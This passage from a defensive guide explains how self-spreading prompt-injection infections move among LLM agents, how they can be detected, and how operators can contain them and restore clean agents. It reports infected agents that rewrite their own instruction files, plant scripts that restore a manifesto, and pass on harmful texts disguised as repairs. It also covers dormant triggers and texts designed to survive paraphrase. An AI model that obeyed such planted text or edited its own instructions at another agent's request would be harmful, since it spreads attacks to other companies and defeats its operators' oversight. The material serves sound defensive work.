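In the DeepSeek team, 25% of agents were already wrong before any discussion, so G-Safeguard prevented most of the spread. It also worked on teams of up to 80 agents after training on teams of eight. But under tool attacks, Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts tested. These models are from 2024, and current agents may produce different patterns.

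You can't tell from an accuracy figure how many clean agents a detector flags. In a team of eight with one attacker, a detector that flagged nobody would label 87.5% of the agents correctly. G-Safeguard is clearly more useful than that, but an operator would need to measure its false alarms separately before using it to cut off real agents. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

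The company could use such a detector on its purchasing, finance and warehouse agents, whose messages it can read. It sees only one side of the supplier's network, but it can still compare suppliers with one another. If 39 suppliers' agents never ask about stock levels and the fortieth asks every day, someone should find out why. This comparison fails when all the agents have the same problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a widely shared skill or memory record can plant the same hidden instruction in every agent, so no agent looks unusual.

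### What a test result is worth

Suppose that 2% of suppliers' agents are compromised, and that the company has a behavioural test that flags 80% of compromised agents and 5% of clean ones. These are made-up figures, but the calculation is the same for real ones. Among 1,000 suppliers' agents, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
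| All | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged agents are compromised, so a flag means about a 25% chance of compromise. Among the 935 that passed, four are compromised, or about 0.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same results directly:

$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 25\%$$

$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.20}{0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.4\%$$

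Most flags are false alarms here because clean agents are so much more common. The starting figure, called the prior, therefore matters a great deal:

| Prior | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |

The company has to estimate the prior probability that the supplier's agent is compromised. News of an active attack on the agent's software would justify a higher estimate, and a long record of normal dealings would justify a somewhat lower one. The company can estimate the test's error rates by running the test on its own clean agents and on isolated copies of them that carry a harmless self-copying instruction.

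A second flag helps if it comes from a different kind of test. A compromised agent is 16 times as likely as a clean one to be flagged (80% against 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of compromise by 16. The odds start at 1 to 49. They rise to 16 to 49 after one flag and 256 to 49 after two, a probability of 84%. Repeating the same test adds much less, because whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause another.

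### When the infection is dormant

These tests can miss a compromised agent that behaves normally until something triggers the infection. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists possible triggers, including a date, a combination of ordinary words, a particular tool and a series of events spread over several turns. No tester can try every possible trigger. The same difficulty applies to backdoors in a model's weights.

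If the infection is dormant and the test can't trigger it, the compromised agent passes as often as a clean one, 95% of the time. The formula becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = 2\%$$

Passing the test does not change the probability that the counterpart is compromised, however many times it passes. A flag would also be uninformative, since it could only be a false alarm.

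In practice, some infections would be dormant and others active. If half of the compromised agents had dormant infections, a pass would lower the chance of compromise from 2% to 1.2%, rather than to 0.4%.

A pass also becomes weaker evidence over time, because the supplier's agent keeps reading new material. If one clean agent in 1,000 became compromised each week, the 0.4% would return to 2% in about 16 weeks. A test just before a large order is better evidence than one from the day the supplier signed up.

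### Continuing, restricting or ending the exchange

Whether the company should continue, restrict or end the exchange depends on how likely it is that the supplier's agent is compromised and on the consequences of each choice. Continuing means dealing with the agent under the limits that apply to every supplier. Restricting means accepting only the five-field price format, keeping the supplier's free text out of the model's context and having a person approve each order. Ending means closing the exchange and doing without the supplier until someone has resolved the matter.

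Suppose a compromised agent would cost the company €20,000 under the normal limits and €8,000 under restrictions. The restrictions cost €200 in staff time, and finding another supplier costs €4,000. The expected cost of each choice is its own cost plus the chance of compromise multiplied by the loss a compromise would still cause under that choice.

| Evidence | Chance of compromise | Continue | Restrict | End | Cheapest |
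|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, or a pass that couldn't reveal the infection | 2% | €400 | €360 | €4,000 | Restrict |
| Pass | 0.4% | €86 | €234 | €4,000 | Continue |
| One flag | 25% | €4,923 | €2,169 | €4,000 | Restrict |
| Two independent flags | 84% | €16,787 | €6,915 | €4,000 | End |

With these costs, the company should restrict the exchange when the chance of compromise is above 1.7% and end it above 47.5%. The first threshold is the €200 that restrictions cost, divided by the €12,000 of loss they would prevent. The second is the extra €3,800 that ending the exchange costs, divided by the €8,000 of loss that restrictions would not prevent. A company with tighter spending limits has less to lose, so both thresholds would be higher and it could deal with unknown suppliers more freely.

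As a working rule for the purchasing agent:

- **Continue** after a recent pass on a test that could plausibly have revealed an active infection, if the supplier's identity checks out and nothing else looks wrong. The normal limits stay in place, since no test rules out a dormant infection.
- **Restrict** a new supplier from the start, and any supplier after one unexplained flag, a failed attestation or a long gap since the last test.
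- **End** the exchange after two independent flags, or after one action that a clean agent would almost never take, such as asking the purchasing agent to edit its instruction files.

A single action can be enough to conclude that an agent is probably compromised, if clean agents rarely take that action. Suppose one compromised agent in ten asks for such an edit, but only one clean agent in 10,000 does. The request is then 1,000 times as likely to come from a compromised agent as from a clean one, which raises a 2% prior probability of compromise to 95%.

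Before counting any flag against the supplier, the company should confirm that the message was sent from the supplier's account with its key. Otherwise a competitor could get the supplier cut off by sending suspicious messages in its name. Before the company ends the relationship for good, a person should also call the supplier on a number the company already had, because the supplier may not know that its agent is compromised.

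## Responding when an infection is found

An infection may first appear as an odd paragraph at the end of a summary, or a start-up step in AGENTS.md that nobody remembers adding. Deleting the text and restarting the agent destroys evidence and may leave other copies behind, including on other companies' systems.

Official guidance on such incidents is mostly checklists. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that operators test their procedures for containing a compromised agent and recovering afterwards. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) and the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) give more detailed steps. OWASP's clean-up steps deal mainly with model files and training data. The coalition's framework is more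 useful here because it has separate steps for systems with memory, retrieval and tools.

### The order of work

1. Stop outgoing messages. The operator blocks the agent's email, orders and writes to shared folders from outside the agent, then pauses the agent without shutting it down.
2. Preserve evidence. The operator copies the agent's context, files, memory, retrieval index and logs. The logs should include the model's exact outputs, because the same input may produce a different answer next time.
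3. Revoke credentials. OWASP advises replacing the keys, tokens and secrets used during the period of exposure. The operator should then check that the old ones fail, since some software keeps relying on a permission it checked earlier.
4. Find every stored copy of the hostile text, including copies in places the agent wrote to.
5. Restore from a state known to be clean, and close the route by which the text got in.
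6. Warn counterparts.
7. Reconnect in stages, with closer monitoring than before.

The coalition puts forensic copying before containment because resetting an agent's memory destroys its contents. But an infected agent may reach another victim while the operator copies files. The operator can avoid this conflict by first blocking messages at the gateway, which changes nothing on the agent's machine. If the agent runs in a disposable container, the operator must make the copies before the session ends and the container disappears.

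Some warnings must go out before step 6. If the logs show that a suspect message reached another company, someone should tell a person there immediately, preferably by phone. A written warning should describe the hostile text without including it, because the recipient's AI assistant may read the email first.

### Why a restart is not enough

Restarting an agent or clearing its conversation removes only what was in its context. The infections in *Mind Viruses* survived both because they were also stored in the agents' files.

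*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* lists places where text can persist: instruction and identity files, long-term memory, daily notes, scheduled tasks, workflow files, scripts, cached summaries and shared message logs. An operator should also check mailboxes, backups and retrieval indexes. An index may hold its own copy of a document's text, so after someone deletes an email, the software may still retrieve its text. The coalition advises removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings.

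Scripts left by an infected agent can undo a clean-up. Some of the agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues infected with AI supremacy wrote a program that added their manifesto to any file in the folder that lacked it. If an operator cleaned the memory files but missed such a program, it would add the manifesto back the next time it ran.

The paused session should not resume either, because Wu and colleagues found that models often finish harmful work they inherit half-done. The restored agent needs a new session, and a person should enter its task again.

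Agents that share files or messages also have to be cleaned together. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once much of a network is infected, most of the infected agents must be reset at the same time, or the remaining ones will reinfect them.

### Tracing the spread

Suppose the company left the purchasing agent's AGENTS.md writable. On Wednesday, a routine comparison with the approved version shows a new start-up step that tells the agent to fetch "current terms" from an unfamiliar web address and include them in every summary.

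The coalition recommends logging the time, the account, the model's input and output, the documents retrieved, the tools called and a session identifier. With those records, the operator can trace backwards from AGENTS.md to the session that changed it, and then to what that session had read. To trace forwards, the operator marks the first hostile item as suspect, finds every session that read it, and marks everything those sessions wrote afterwards. The operator then repeats this for each newly marked item until there are none left.

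| Time | Session | Read | Wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | Purchasing agent | Supplier's message | AGENTS.md, a summary |
| Monday 14:00 | Finance agent | The summary | A payment note |
| Tuesday 08:00 | Purchasing agent | AGENTS.md | An email to a second supplier |
| Tuesday 08:30 | Warehouse agent | Delivery calendar | A stock report |

The rule marks everything in the last column except the stock report. A mark means only that an item could contain the text or its effects, so the payment note may be harmless. Since the purchasing agent loads AGENTS.md at every start, everything it has written since Monday morning is suspect. After a few weeks, the trace could mark most of the company's recent files, in which case the operator should start with files that agents load automatically and messages that left the company.

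Logs need protection from the agents whose actions they record. The Australian Signals Directorate advises giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. It also describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and approves payments with the agent's excessive permissions. The agent's own account made the payments, so the log entries look legitimate and don't show whose instructions the agent was following.

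An AI model can help read the logs, but doing so exposes it to the hostile text in them. The coalition warns that attackers may target AI-based investigation tools and suggests running them in a sandbox. The model should also be unable to send messages or change files.

### When the copies no longer match

A search for a message's exact wording misses altered copies. In one chain in *Mind Viruses*, the original message asked agents to record their stance on AI rights in SOUL.md. Several hops later, an agent was passing on a "COVENANT.md" about a chain of minds, and the part about rights had gone, so a search for "AI rights" would have missed it.

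An attacker can also design text to survive rewording. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a system in which one model writes candidate texts, a second summarises or paraphrases them as an agent might, and a third judges whether the result would still persist, spread and have its intended effect. The paper withholds the texts and detailed results.

The operator should first search for details that must stay exactly the same for the attack to work, such as a web address, a file name or a bank account number. In the purchasing example, the unfamiliar address is a better search term than any sentence around it. A language model can then look for text with a similar purpose, such as rules for future sessions or requests to pass something on, and a person can review what it finds.

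Tracing who read what doesn't depend on wording, so it can find copies that both searches miss. It fails where the records have gaps. If an employee pasted part of the summary into an email by hand, the agents' logs won't show it.

### Cowpox

All of this assumes the operator can reach the infected agents. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the defender controls only a few agents in a large network. The method is named after the mild disease that protects people against smallpox.

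*Cowpox* uses the setting of *Agent Smith*, in which an altered picture spreads among image-reading agents. A Cowpox agent takes part in the chats as usual, but a model checks its answers for harmful content. When the check flags an answer, the agent makes a "cure" picture that produces normal answers and replaces the attack picture in its album. The cure scores slightly higher than the attack picture when an infected agent chooses what to share, so other agents choose the cure and pass it on. It also protects clean agents until newer pictures replace it in their albums.

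Let *ε* be the chance that a cured agent converts an infected one when it sends the cure, and *η* the chance that an infected agent converts a cured one back. The researchers prove that the infection dies out if

$$\varepsilon > \eta$$

The proof assumes that chat histories are unlimited and that agents recover only with the cure. In the experiments, the defender controlled four of 128 agents, all running LLaVA-1.5. The ranges cover four versions of the attack and two ways of making the cure.

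| Share of agents | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at the peak | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |
| Infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |

Cowpox was therefore much better at curing agents than at protecting them, and most had already been infected before the cure took over. With 16 Cowpox agents, the peak fell to about 40%. These results are better than those in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, where Cowpox only slowed the attack.

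The model that checks for harmful content doesn't have to be very accurate, because a Cowpox agent usually sees the attack picture several times and has several chances to catch it. When asked once, the model misjudged about 15% of test answers. The cure has drawbacks, though. Agents tended to keep choosing the same one or two cure pictures, which made their conversations repetitive, and the cure could not fully restore information lost to the attack.

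The researchers also let an attacker obtain the cure and build a new attack picture from it. This caused a second wave, which peaked much lower than the first. They argue that the defender has the easier task, because a cure needs only a high score, while an attack picture must also produce harmful output. That is plausible for this setting, but they tested only one kind of system, and text agents don't use a similar score to choose what to pass on.

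### Agents that talk each other out of it

Persuasion can have a similar effect among text agents. In *Mind Viruses*, agents that had been warned persuaded infected partners to clean their own SOUL.md files, though Papadopoulos and colleagues don't say how often this worked. One cured agent's new SOUL.md listed the tricks in the planted text, such as the claim that no verification was needed, and credited the agent that had caught it. It also included an instruction to assume that the cured agent's files could be compromised.

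This is a welcome result, but the operator should still replace the cured agent's file of standing instructions with the approved version. Another agent had persuaded the cured agent to rewrite those instructions, which is also how the infection had spread. One of the new rules was to consult other agents when unsure, and an attacker could exploit that.

### Whether a cure should spread by itself

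The case for a self-spreading cure is strongest in a large network whose infected agents belong to thousands of people. Nobody can contact all the owners in time, and every hour of delay means more infections. Cowpox suggests that a few defended agents could shrink such an outbreak.

However, the cure would change the memory of agents whose owners never agreed to it, and its author could not be sure of the effects. The Welchia worm set a precedent in 2003. It broke into Windows computers, removed the Blaster worm and tried to install Microsoft's security patch, but its own traffic disrupted many networks.

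The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) sensibly recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". It doesn't discuss self-spreading cures, but a cure that spread beyond the defender's own systems would probably meet none of these conditions. The owners of the other systems haven't approved it, its author doesn't control where it stops, and nobody can easily recall copies that other agents have reworded.

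Attackers could also disguise harmful text as a cure. Some of the harmful texts in *Mind Viruses* already looked like cures. The one that ran an unknown install script was called a "Survival Kit" for recovering after a memory wipe, and the one that deleted people's files was called a "Workspace Reset Protocol". An agent that accepts repairs from strangers would be easier to infect with texts like these.

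Owners could agree in advance to accept signed repairs from a named organisation. This would deal with the problems of consent and imitation, but the organisation could then send the repair directly, as software companies do with updates. Within a single company, an administrator can replace the files on every agent. A self-spreading cure therefore makes sense only where direct updates can't reach the agents and their owners have agreed to it beforehand, with a limit on where it can spread and an expiry date. Agents can still warn one another, as long as a warning never gives the recipient a reason to edit its own instructions.

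### Restoring the purchasing agent

When the company finds the new start-up step on Wednesday, it blocks the purchasing agent's messages and orders. It also pauses the finance and warehouse agents, because both read the shared folder. Buyers place urgent orders by hand. After securing the evidence, the company revokes the agents' credentials and phones the second supplier about Tuesday's email.

The supplier's message arrived on Monday, so the company restores all three agents from Friday's backup rather than Tuesday's, which is more recent but contains the infection. Before restoring, the company compares the instruction files in Friday's backup with the approved versions, in case the trace missed an earlier infection. It then makes those files read-only, rebuilds the retrieval index without the suspect documents and re-enters any genuine changes since Friday from its own order records.

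The company can't revoke information that has already leaked. Buyers should assume the supplier knows the most the company will pay, and should get competing quotes. They should also check every order and payment since Monday. If personal data leaked, EU law may require the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy gradually when a company first deploys it. The same approach suits a restored agent. The periods in this table are examples.

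| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Handle invented orders with no network, with the captured text among its inputs | It doesn't follow the text or copy it into any file |
| Internal work | Draft orders for a person to send | A week without unexplained file changes or connections |
| Other suppliers | Accept prices in the five-field format, then free text | Two weeks without a suspicious output, and no new cases among the other agents |
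| The original supplier | Accept only the five fields, with a person approving each order | The supplier meets the conditions below |

The isolated test needs the network switched off completely, because separate containers can still share a default network. A pass shows only that the agent resisted that text on those occasions, so the later stages still matter.

Before dealing with the supplier's agent again, the company needs to call someone at the supplier, on a number it already had, and find out how and when the text entered the supplier's systems. The supplier should then confirm that it has restored the agent to a version from before then, cleaned every system that shares files with it, and replaced its keys. If nobody can identify the source, it may infect the restored agent again. If the supplier planted the text deliberately, technical checks do not justify resuming dealings with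 it.

The company can then test the agent, but one pass is not enough after a known infection. Suppose the explanation is credible, but the company still thinks there is a 50% chance that the clean-up missed something. In the test from the previous section, a compromised agent passes 20% of the time and a clean one 95%. Each independent pass therefore multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

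| Independent passes | Chance of compromise | Cheapest choice at the earlier costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No dealings |
| 1 | 17% | Restricted dealings |
| 2 | 4.2% | Restricted dealings |
| 3 | 0.9% | Normal limits |

The three passes have to come from different kinds of test, such as planted test data, challenge questions and a comparison with other suppliers' agents. At least one test should recreate the conditions under which the supplier's agent sent the hostile text, because passing a test that can't trigger the infection leaves the chance that the agent is infected at 50%.
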